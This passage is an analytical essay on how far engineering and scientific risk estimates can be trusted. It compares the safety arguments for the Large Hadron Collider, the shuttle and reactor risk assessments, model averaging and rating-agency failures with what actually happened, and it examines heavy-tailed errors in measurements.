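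Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in an argument on which the collider's safety assessment had depended. That seems fair for vacuum decay, since nobody could survive to observe a region that had already been destroyed. It is less clear for strangelets, because astronomers on Earth would survive to see a strangelet blow up a distant star, so the supernova evidence does not have the same weakness. The repair also relies on a complicated model of planet formation and on a disputed kind of reasoning about observers. The episode best establishes that a gap in a prominent safety argument can go unnoticed for five years, although fixing this gap left the conclusion standing.

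### Three arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

By the time the Large Hadron Collider was ready in 2008, most of the concern was about black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space suggested that its collisions might produce microscopic ones. Physicists who studied the possibility assumed that these would evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation. In 2001 two of them proposed using a collider to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics asked whether it was wise to rely on a process that still needed testing.

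In their 2008 analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answer this criticism with three successive arguments. The first, that black holes would evaporate rapidly, draws on several physical theories, so it does not depend on any one of them. The second is that black holes made by cosmic rays would have carried electric charge, which would have stopped them inside the Earth, where they have done no harm. The collider's black holes could then be dangerous only if black holes lost their charge quickly without evaporating, which is unlikely under known physics.

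The longest part of the paper assumes that black holes are stable and neutral. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the scale at which the extra dimensions affect gravity. If that scale is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. If growth could be faster, the great age of white dwarfs and neutron stars is evidence against such black holes. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but concluded that "there is no risk of any significance whatsoever from such black holes."

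Ord and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. Under their illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument fails, multiplied by the fallback probability (the chance of disaster if it does fail), must be below about 1.5 in ten million. A higher error rate therefore requires a lower fallback probability.

| Chance that the safety argument fails | Basis for the figure | Highest acceptable fallback probability |
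|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Ord and colleagues' allowance for the sake of argument | 1 in 650 |
| 0.1% | Low estimate from retractions | 1 in 6,500 |
| 0.3% | 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | High estimate from retractions | 1 in 65,000 |
| 6% | Major errors in mathematics papers, before August 2026 | 1 in 390,000 |

Ord and colleagues wanted specialists from outside physics to help estimate these numbers, but they expected the collider to start without further analysis, and it did.

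Error rates for ordinary papers may be far too high for the physicists' argument, which fails only if all three of its parts fail. If the first part had a one in 100 chance of failing, the second a one in ten chance given that the first had failed, and the third a one in 100 chance given that both had, the whole argument would fail once in 100,000 times. The fallback could then be as high as 1.5%. These figures are only illustrative. The last two parts also both depend on what cosmic rays do, so a misunderstanding of cosmic rays could undermine both.

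The other reply is that a fallback of one in 1,000 may be much too high, because a mistake in Giddings and Mangano's treatment of neutron stars would leave most of the cosmic-ray evidence intact. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, based its safety case largely on that evidence, which covers dangers nobody has thought of as well as black holes. Critics can answer that slow-moving products and the selection of observers both weaken the cosmic-ray evidence, as they did at Brookhaven. Physicists have since allowed for both problems, but each correction added steps that could also be wrong.

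### What survival since then shows

The Brookhaven collider ran for more than twenty years, and the Large Hadron Collider has been colliding beams, with long breaks, since 2009, and neither has destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies here too, because anyone who asks in 2026 whether the colliders were safe will necessarily find that the Earth survived. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the survival record as evidence of safety.

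Even at face value, survival is weak evidence about small probabilities. Suppose that in 2008 someone thought it equally likely that the Large Hadron Collider was harmless and that it had a 0.15% chance of destroying the Earth. Survival was almost certain either way, so it lowers the probability that the collider was dangerous only from 50% to 49.96%. If the dangerous possibility had instead carried a 50% chance of disaster, its probability would have fallen to 33%. The record is therefore evidence against the view that disaster was likely, but not against the view of Ord and colleagues, who were concerned with risks well below 1%. It is also weaker evidence about slow disasters, since a black hole that needed centuries to consume the Earth would not be noticeable yet.

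The collider's experiments provide more direct evidence. Physicists have searched their data for microscopic black holes and found none. Black holes too heavy for the collider to make could still be possible, but they would not make running it dangerous.

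## Engineering risk estimates against the accident record

No collider has had the accident that its safety report ruled out, so the reports' accuracy is hard to check. Rockets and nuclear reactors have failed often enough that the risks calculated beforehand can be compared with what happened.

Engineers usually calculate such risks by **probabilistic risk assessment** (PRA). Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake, and trace what else would have to go wrong for each one to end in disaster. They estimate how often each part fails, multiply the probabilities along each sequence of failures, and add the results. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the method as a way to answer three questions: what can go wrong,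 how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

The total is an internal probability. It leaves out any sequence that nobody listed, and it can be far too low if the analysts treat related failures as independent. Raju (2014) recounts in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure in 1966 by multiplying together a one-in-100 chance of failure for each of three major subsystems. Raju also considers the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 85 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Analysts have allowed for shared causes of failure since the 1970s, but they can include only the causes they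 think of.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. Feynman (1986) pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

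Feynman found no sound basis for that figure, and the available records contradicted it. The launch range's safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature design. Special care, he thought, might bring it slightly below one in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the record came from unmanned rockets, and that with a crew aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

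Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. NASA's managers put the chance of a failure at one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. Feynman used the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gave a chance of one in 500 per engine per flight. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. That outcome had a better than even chance if NASA's engineers were right, but only about a 7% chance if the consultant's higher figure was right and every such failure would have been fatal.

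The second loss came in 2003, when Columbia broke up during re-entry. The shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights, so the final record was about one loss in 68 flights. The table compares this rate with the estimates Feynman reported and the formal estimates collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2015).

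| Date | Basis of the estimate | Estimated chance of loss per flight | Final loss rate divided by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 15 to 150 |
| 1983 | Judgment combined with failure data | 1 in 35 | 0.5 |
| 1986 | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | 1.5 |
| 1995 | PRA of part of the shuttle | 1 in 131 | 1.9 |
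| 1998 | Similar PRA, unpublished | 1 in 234 | 3.5 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Two losses are too few to rank most of these estimates. They are compatible with any constant risk between about one in 560 and one in 19 per flight, at the usual 95% level. But they are enough to reject management's figure, under which the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million. The last estimates match the record closely, but this proves little because the analysts already knew about both accidents.

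The risk also changed over time. Hamlin and colleagues (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the final PRA and thirty years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They estimated a risk of one in 12 for the first flight, in 1981, and found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights. If the risk was one in 12 on each flight, the chance of no loss in the 24 flights before Challenger's last was only about 12%, which is low but not implausible.

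The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, and more foam came loose and hit the shuttle. Changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%.

The engineers' estimate of one in 100 was about eight times too low for a risk of one in 12, and management's was more than 8,000 times too low. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme, said in an interview reposted by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Nobody could have known it exactly, but the 1983 estimate of one in 35 was within a factor of three.

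### What a careful analysis would have missed

A PRA can omit a cause of accidents or rate it too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett call these **unknown and underappreciated risks**. To measure these risks, they compared two versions of the late shuttle model. One was the recalculation by Hamlin and colleagues, which included the lessons of both accidents. In the other, they reduced the two risks that the accidents had revealed. The first was a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, which destroyed Challenger after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal. The second was debris hitting the shuttle during launch, as when foam made a hole in Columbia's wing.

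The second version approximates what a thorough PRA would have produced without those lessons. The actual risk was about five times this known risk just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times before the 87th flight, in 1997. The curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the known risk starts at about one in 45. A careful analysis in the early 1980s would therefore have put the risk several times too low, but NASA would still have learned from it that the shuttle was very dangerous.

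Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle, but both dangers were underappreciated. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, as deep as a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, and that any erosion therefore meant something was happening that nobody understood and that could be worse next time. Officials also relied on a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice what it predicted and others were half.

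The factor of five depends on several judgments. For the two reduced risks, the researchers used the values analysts assigned near the end of the programme, after NASA had improved the design. Analysts in 1986 might have rated the original design's dangers higher or lower. The second version also keeps everything else NASA learned in thirty years. For instance, NASA added the risk from flight software to the shuttle's PRA after an analysis that Orr (2015) contributed to. A real PRA in 1986 would have lacked many such additions, so it might have missed more than the factor of five suggests. But analysts who have just seen a shuttle destroyed may overrate the danger that destroyed it, which would make the factor too large.

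### New rockets and the size of the margin

Other rockets give a larger sample. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen had flown at least five times by 1999. In the first five launches of each, 21 of 75 failed, or 28%. The failure rate across all launches of the 19 systems was about 7%.

This drop measures hidden faults only indirectly, since most of these programmes never had a PRA to compare with the results. Part of the improvement came from better technology and from reducing known dangers. After allowing for that, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that total risk at the start of the programme was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. For the American Delta, they estimated that total risk was about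 equal to the known risk, because engineers had already found most of the faults in its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of ten launches in its first year.

The researchers estimate that total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, as engineers fix each cause of failure that appears. But Hamlin and colleagues found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps and sometimes rose. Flying more often reduces risk only if engineers find and fix the main dangers. The shuttle's largest improvements came after significant events such as the two accidents.

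From these cases Benjamin and colleagues derived guidelines for how much risk to add to a PRA's result before a system first operates.

| Conditions | Risk to add |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelled off | None |
| New system using familiar technology, with little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About the same as the known risk |
| New technology with moderate time pressure, or with significant time pressure but safety ahead of cost | About 2 times the known risk |
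| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management | About 4 times the known risk |
| The same with extreme time pressure, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 times the known risk |

Adding four times the known risk makes the total five times as large, so a PRA result of one in 500 becomes one in 100. To meet a limit of one in 500, the PRA result would have to be one in 2,500.

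Much of this table is judgment. Most rows rest mainly on one launch system, and the researchers decided which features of its management explained the result. Their own analysis found almost no unknown risk for Delta, yet the row based on Delta doubles the PRA's risk estimate, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't come from the data. Benjamin and colleagues say the guidelines are not meant to be prescriptive and apply only to a full PRA whose known risk is consistent with experience of similar systems.

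The table is also based on the assumption that unknown risk rises and falls with known risk. The researchers argue that safety measures often protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting shuttles in orbit for foam damage, which would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They accept that a fix aimed only at one known danger would not protect against others.

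In the basic formula, by contrast, the risk from a flawed argument is a separate term that does not shrink just because the calculated risk does. On the fitted curve, the known risk of the first shuttle flight was a little over 2%, and the overlooked dangers added about 6 percentage points, making the total about four times the known risk. If engineers had reduced the known risk to one in a million without changing the seals or the foam, the total would have been about 60,000 times the known risk. The factors in the table come mostly from systems that failed in at least a few percent of their early launches, so they are a poor guide to correcting a calculated risk of one in a billion.

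### Reactor core melts

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at an American reactor at one in 20,000 per year. Apostolakis and Mosleh later treated the study as one expert's opinion. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three well-known accidents in which fuel melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate.

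Benjamin and colleagues think that only Fukushima came from a risk that analysts already knew. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to work out what was wrong, a problem the study had left out of the relevant calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses at the time did not cover. By their count, known risks caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure. But one accident is weak evidence of a match, and the researchers acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

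No commercial reactor has melted down since Fukushima. The German nuclear safety organisation GRS counts 415 reactors in operation worldwide, which add roughly that many reactor-years each year, so the total will reach about 21,000 by the end of 2026. The rate of core melts has therefore fallen from one in 5,000 reactor-years to about one in 7,000, which is still roughly three times the 1975 estimate. This is only weak evidence that reactors have become safer, because even at the old rate there was about a 30% chance of no core melt in this period.

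Raju gets eight accidents by the end of 2012, instead of three, by counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately and including partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. That makes the rate one in 1,900 reactor-years. Raju compares it with PRA results for newer designs: one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR, one in 2 million for the American AP1000, and one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India.

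The test starts by treating all possible accident rates as equally likely and assumes that accidents occur independently at a constant rate. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some very small value λ is about

(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

With eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, the result for the EPR's claimed rate is 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Allowing for the possibility that reactors became up to fifty times safer as the industry gained experience gives 1 × 10⁻¹¹. According to Raju, the record has conclusively falsified the industry's claims.

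Like the calculations it is used to criticise, the test depends on its model being right. The figure of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ holds only if the accident rate of new designs can be estimated from old accidents. Raju warns against treating the figures as precise, but maintains that the probability is extremely small under any reasonable assumptions. Much of that result, however, comes from assuming that new designs are at most fifty times safer. A fifty-fold improvement on one in 1,900 gives about one in 95,000, and the rate claimed for the EPR is about fifteen times lower still. Someone who thinks a new design might be a thousand times safer than the old average will not find the test persuasive.

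After Fukushima, several other researchers published accident rates based on world statistics, ranging from about one per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 500. George Apostolakis, by then a commissioner at the NRC, started the project that produced the reply by Siu and colleagues. Their main objection is that pooling the world's reactors treats them as identical and unchanging. PRA results for American reactors alone range from about four in a million to one in 10,000 per year, and operators have made many improvements in response to accidents and PRAs. A regulator also cannot use a world average to judge whether a particular change would make a particular plant safer. Siu and colleagues accept, however, that analysts should re-examine their methods if there is a large gap between the statistics and the PRAs.

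Restricting the count to American reactors avoids some of the problem. They had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues estimate a rate of about one accident in 3,300 reactor-years, with a 90% range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,250. The average of recent PRA results for 61 American reactors is about one in 20,000, which is about a sixth of the accident-based estimate but well within its range. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, there would still have been about a 17% chance of at least one accident. The average equals the 1975 figure, but the two cover different risks, since the older study did not calculate the core-melt risk from earthquakes, fires or floods.

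The accident record rules out the idea that reactors in general have accidents only once in a million years of operation, and it suggests that PRAs have tended to understate the risk. But the NRC is right that the record cannot give the accident rate of a particular plant or a new design. If the old record doesn't apply to a new reactor, though, the manufacturers have hardly any operating evidence for their figure, which depends almost entirely on the argument that produced it.

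The basic formula handles this case better than Raju's test. Suppose that the EPR's PRA has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the reactor is only as safe as the average American plant appears to be in recent PRAs. The overall chance of core damage is then about one in 180,000 per year, or eight times the manufacturer's figure. If we instead assume that a reactor with a flawed PRA has the world rate of one in 5,000, the overall chance is about one in 48,000.

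This correction is still needed when a PRA reports its own margin of error. Siu and colleagues explain that published ranges typically cover doubt about the numbers put into the model, but not doubt about the model itself or about accidents outside its scope. In 1978, the NRC stated that it did not regard the 1975 study's estimates of overall accident risk as reliable.

### Estimates that held up or were too pessimistic

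Some parts of reactor PRAs have been accurate. The NRC found that the failure rates PRAs used for individual components were generally consistent with later operating records. It also checked five types of larger system. Four agreed reasonably well with the PRA estimates, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. Judging by later statistics, early analysts overestimated how often accident-starting events would occur because they relied on experts' guesses.

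Components are much easier to assess than whole plants because engineers can count failures over many thousands of operations of similar pumps and valves. The PRA rates came from earlier records of the same kind, so much of the agreement is unsurprising. The missing causes at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl involved operators who misunderstood what the reactor was doing or took actions that nobody had modelled, and accurate failure rates for pumps could not have corrected either omission.

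NASA's estimates for the Apollo Moon programme were far too pessimistic. One early estimate was that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely, and a probabilistic risk assessment put the chance of success below 5% (Jones 2021, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six out of seven attempts, and none died in space, although three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million.

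The early numbers may have been less wrong than this suggests. Jones writes that awareness of the risk after the fire led to an intense focus on safety, so the spacecraft that flew may have been much safer than the one the analysts assessed. An estimate that prompts people to fix a problem will look too pessimistic afterwards. But NASA's administrator worried that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment. Jones argues that this decision led to the shuttle's dangerous design, which had no escape system for the crew. The decision also left NASA with little analysis of its own to challenge management's estimate of one in 100,000.

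### Calculated risks and unsupported ones

Judged by the accident record, a serious analysis needs a much smaller correction than a bare assertion. The estimates in the shuttle PRAs and the reactor study were mostly within a factor of two to ten of the later record or of a better-informed analysis. NASA management's figure was wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The error in the 1982 estimate, which rested on engineering judgment alone, was between these.

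A formal calculation can still be wrong by more than a factor of ten. When Boeing sought certification for its 787 airliner, it estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in every 10 million flight hours. Raju notes that this happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. Bad luck is a poor explanation, since the chance of two such events in so few hours would have been about one in 74,000 if Boeing's estimate had been right.

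The battery case drew public attention because the estimate failed, and many accurate predictions for other aircraft parts surely drew none. But the accident record can also make estimates look more accurate than they are. When a PRA gives a risk of one in 10 million per year, decades may pass before the record can show that the true risk is 100 times higher. Until then, engineers can compare predictions with outcomes only for the systems that have failed most often.

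## Statistical models and the uncertainty they leave out

Scientific measurements and statistical forecasts are easier to check than accident estimates, because a better measurement or the event itself often comes within a few years. They usually include a margin of error. About 5% of true values should fall outside a 95% range, but the actual share is often several times higher.

### What a margin of error assumes

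As in reactor risk assessments, the stated margin of error usually covers parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, traces this to how analysts choose a model's structure, such as a straight line linking temperature to failures. They commonly try several structures, choose the one that fits best, and then calculate the margin of error as if they had already known that structure was correct.

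Searching for a good fit can also produce unfounded confidence. Draper describes a simulation that applied 114 ways of choosing a model to random data containing no real relationship. The p-value, the probability of getting such a good fit by chance, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged below 0.001 for the most opportunistic method and below 0.01 for every method that used a standard procedure to select variables.

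In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University tried to forecast the price of oil. They ran 10 economic models under 12 scenarios, but their report focused on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread among them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The group had warned readers not to treat the reference scenario as a forecast, but governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

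Draper redid the analysis with some weight on all 12 scenarios and an allowance for error in each model's forecast. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. Draper considers $13 "by no means out of the question", but its probability was still less than 1 in 100. Draper chose the weights after the price was known, although other weights gave similar results.

### Averaging over several models

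Draper's method is **Bayesian model averaging**. The analyst lists several structures, gives each a starting probability, and uses the data to update those probabilities. The forecast is then the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities:

P(y | data) = Σ P(Sᵢ | data) × P(y | Sᵢ, data)

Here y is the quantity of interest and the Sᵢ are the listed structures. The variance of the result, a measure of its spread, is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central estimates. Choosing a single model sets the second term to zero.

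Draper's other example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. They had data from 23 earlier flights with six joints each, and the main O-ring had eroded in about 5% of those joints. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, and the forecast for that morning was 31°F.

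Draper considered six models for the chance of erosion in a joint at that temperature. Three used different standard S-shaped curves to link temperature to erosion. A fourth added the pressure used in leak tests, a fifth added a squared temperature term, and the last assumed that temperature had no effect. Draper gave all six the same starting probability.

| Model | Average estimate of the chance of erosion at 31°F | Probability of the model after seeing the data |
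|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28% |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 90% | 29% |
| Temperature, probit curve | 85% | 30% |
| Temperature and test pressure, logistic curve | 88% | 6% |
| Temperature and its square, logistic curve | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 88% | |

The first five models fit the earlier flights about equally well and are almost indistinguishable above 53°F. They disagree at 31°F, the temperature that mattered, because it is far outside the data. A good fit is therefore little help in choosing which of them to trust there.

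An earlier analysis by Dalal and colleagues used only the logistic curve with temperature. It also gave an average of 88%, but with a 90% range of 50% to 100%. Averaging over the six models widens the range to between 33% and 100%. In Draper's terms, the earlier result was as informative as observing about three joints at 31°F, and the averaged result as informative as observing one.

The wider range did not change the decision here, since the launch looked unacceptably dangerous either way. The data were also good enough to discredit the one reassuring model, in which temperature had no effect. Even someone who began 90% sure of that model, and divided the other 10% equally among the remaining models, would have ended about 18% sure of it.

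Averaging over models often improves forecasts as well as widening their ranges. In the examples in *Bayesian model averaging*, a review of the method, averaging predicted new data better than choosing a single model did.

### When no candidate is right

The models' probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the method can only compare the listed models with one another. If all of them are wrong, the least bad one will still get a high probability. A model that nobody listed stays at a probability of zero, whatever the data show.

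Listing every possible model is infeasible, because a fully general model of just ten yes-or-no observations needs 1,023 separate numbers. Draper considers reserving some probability for "other", but sees no way to decide how much to reserve or what "other" should predict. These two quantities are the chance of argument failure and the fallback probability in the basic formula. Averaging over models improves the internal probability but doesn't make the other two numbers easier to choose.

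It also helps little if all the candidates share a bad assumption, as happened with American mortgage securities before 2008. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments. Holders of the safest claims lost money only after defaults had wiped out the riskier ones, so rating agencies could give their top rating, triple-A, to much of a deal backed by risky loans, typically 80% to 95%. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007.

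A simplified example shows how much depends on whether borrowers default independently. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the safest claim on the pool loses money only if more than 30 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 165 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall nationwide, and that each loan's chance of default is 40% if they do and 8.4% if they don't. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the safest claim now loses money about one time in 20. An analyst who estimated the 10% correctly but assumed independence would understate the risk of a loss by a factor of about eight million.

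The agencies had little data on how high-risk mortgages performed when house prices stagnated or fell. Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate report, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's began mass downgrades in July 2007 and eventually cut the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on these securities to junk.

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were even more exposed to the shared assumption, because many repackaged the riskier claims from mortgage pools into new securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes eight mortgage CDOs from one manager, Maxim Group. Two defaulted on interest payments, including those owed to holders of triple-A bonds. The agencies downgraded the other six to junk, including every bond originally rated triple-A. The commission calls this record typical of the industry.

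These figures count downgrades to junk, not defaults, so they don't show how often triple-A securities failed to pay. The agencies were also not neutral forecasters. The chair of the Senate inquiry said, in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that they had let Wall Street influence their analysis for money. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. The episode is good evidence that a shared assumption can ruin thousands of estimates at once, but we can infer little from it about how often honest analysts make such a mistake.

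### How often later values fall outside the range

Physical constants provide a cleaner test, because physicists measure them repeatedly with better instruments and have less to gain from a wrong answer. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) counted how often newer measurements fell outside the 98% range around older ones. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the share was 7% instead of the expected 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Draper notes that about every 20 years, physicists adopted a value for the speed of light that was inconsistent with the stated uncertainty of the previous one.

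A count of this kind does not show how large the misses were. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured their size in 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics, using the standard deviation reported with each old measurement as the unit. Under the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. In these data, 15% to 30% of the new measurements were that far from the old ones, depending on the quantity. About 5% were more than four standard deviations away, roughly 700 times the share that the normal distribution predicts.

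Forecasts did worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the actual populations of 1985, and US government energy projections from the 1980s with the results for 1990. Each projection included a low and a high value. Shlyakhter treated the range between them as a 68% interval, so one standard deviation was half its width. On Shlyakhter's fitted curve, about a third of outcomes were more than three standard deviations from the forecast, compared with one in 370 for a normal distribution.

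Even these figures leave out the worst misses. The physics data exclude all misses of ten standard deviations or more. Shlyakhter's *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994) excludes 31 of 164 countries from the population data because of extreme errors, which had causes such as unexpected migration or politically motivated misreporting. It also excludes 144 of 544 energy projections, about a quarter, because they missed by more than 100 standard deviations.

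Shlyakhter excluded the energy projections because uncertainty about the model's inputs could not explain such large errors. But someone worried about the model itself would want to count those errors. Some of the projections may have had low and high values so close together that even a modest error would look enormous.

### Allowing for error in the margin of error

Shlyakhter's correction treats the reported standard deviation as uncertain. Suppose the true standard deviation is t times the reported one. Since experts are mostly overconfident, t is at least 1, and its probability falls off above 1 like half of a bell curve with width u. The chance of a miss larger than x reported standard deviations is then the normal curve's answer averaged over all values of t:

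S(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) × erfc(x / (t√2)) dt, where f(t) = (1/u) × √(2/π) × exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²)

The function erfc gives the chance of a miss that large in either direction when the true standard deviation is t times the reported one. If u is zero, the reported standard deviation is correct and the result is the normal curve. The true standard deviation averages 1.8 times the reported one when u is 1, and 3.4 times when u is 3.

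Large misses become much more common because they no longer require extraordinary bad luck. They mostly happen when t is close to √(ux). With u at 1, for example, a miss of nine reported standard deviations typically means that the true standard deviation was about three times the reported one and that the result was three true standard deviations off. Both are unlikely, but far less unlikely than a nine-standard-deviation miss on the normal curve. As a result, the chance of a miss falls roughly exponentially with x, whereas on the normal curve it falls with the exponential of x². For misses of at least three standard deviations and u of at least 1, Shlyakhter gives the shortcut

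S(x) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

A u of about 1 fits the physical measurements, and a u of about 3 fits the population and energy projections. A 95% range for a physical measurement should therefore extend 3.8 reported standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.96.

The correction has a large effect on a sea-level forecast. A 1989 model predicted a rise of 33 centimetres by 2050, with a standard deviation of 32 centimetres. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a rise above 150 centimetres would be about one in 8,000. The correction with u = 1 raises it to about 3%. Shlyakhter gives these two probabilities as about five in a million and 1.8%, which would fit a standard deviation of about 27 centimetres.

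Shlyakhter argues that policy should be based on the corrected number. But the corrected curve is symmetric, so it also gives about a 3% chance that the sea will fall by more than 84 centimetres, which few scientists would accept for a warming planet. Shlyakhter recognises that analysts may have to use evidence from outside the model to cut off the long tails and avoid absurd conclusions. Someone still has to decide where to make the cut, because the record of past errors does not show which conclusions are absurd.

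### Tails heavier than exponential

Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) is a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, particle physics, nuclear physics, and comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample. Each quantity had at least five measurements. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty, so the method does not require knowing the true value.

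The table compares Bailey's results with the normal curve and Shlyakhter's shortcut.

| | More than 3 standard deviations | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% | Practically zero |
| Shlyakhter's shortcut, u = 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Shlyakhter's shortcut, u = 3 | 33% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Bailey: medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Bailey: particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
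| Bailey: nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Bailey: laboratory comparisons | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

Shlyakhter's curve for physical measurements fits medicine and physics fairly well up to five standard deviations. At ten, misses are between 6 and 20 times more common than it predicts. Bailey found that a power law describes the tail better. Under an exponential with u at 1, each additional standard deviation cuts the frequency of misses by more than half. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, close to what Bailey found for nuclear physics, doubling the size of the miss cuts the frequency to a quarter. Bailey notes that earlier studies reporting exponential tails had all excluded some measurements. The largest study had dropped the fifth of its data that disagreed most.

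The laboratory comparisons have the heaviest tails, although their participants did not know what answer to expect. In physics, researchers who get a surprising result look harder for mistakes before publishing, and measurements made close together in time agree suspiciously well. Without the influence of researchers' expectations, the tails in physics would probably be heavier too.

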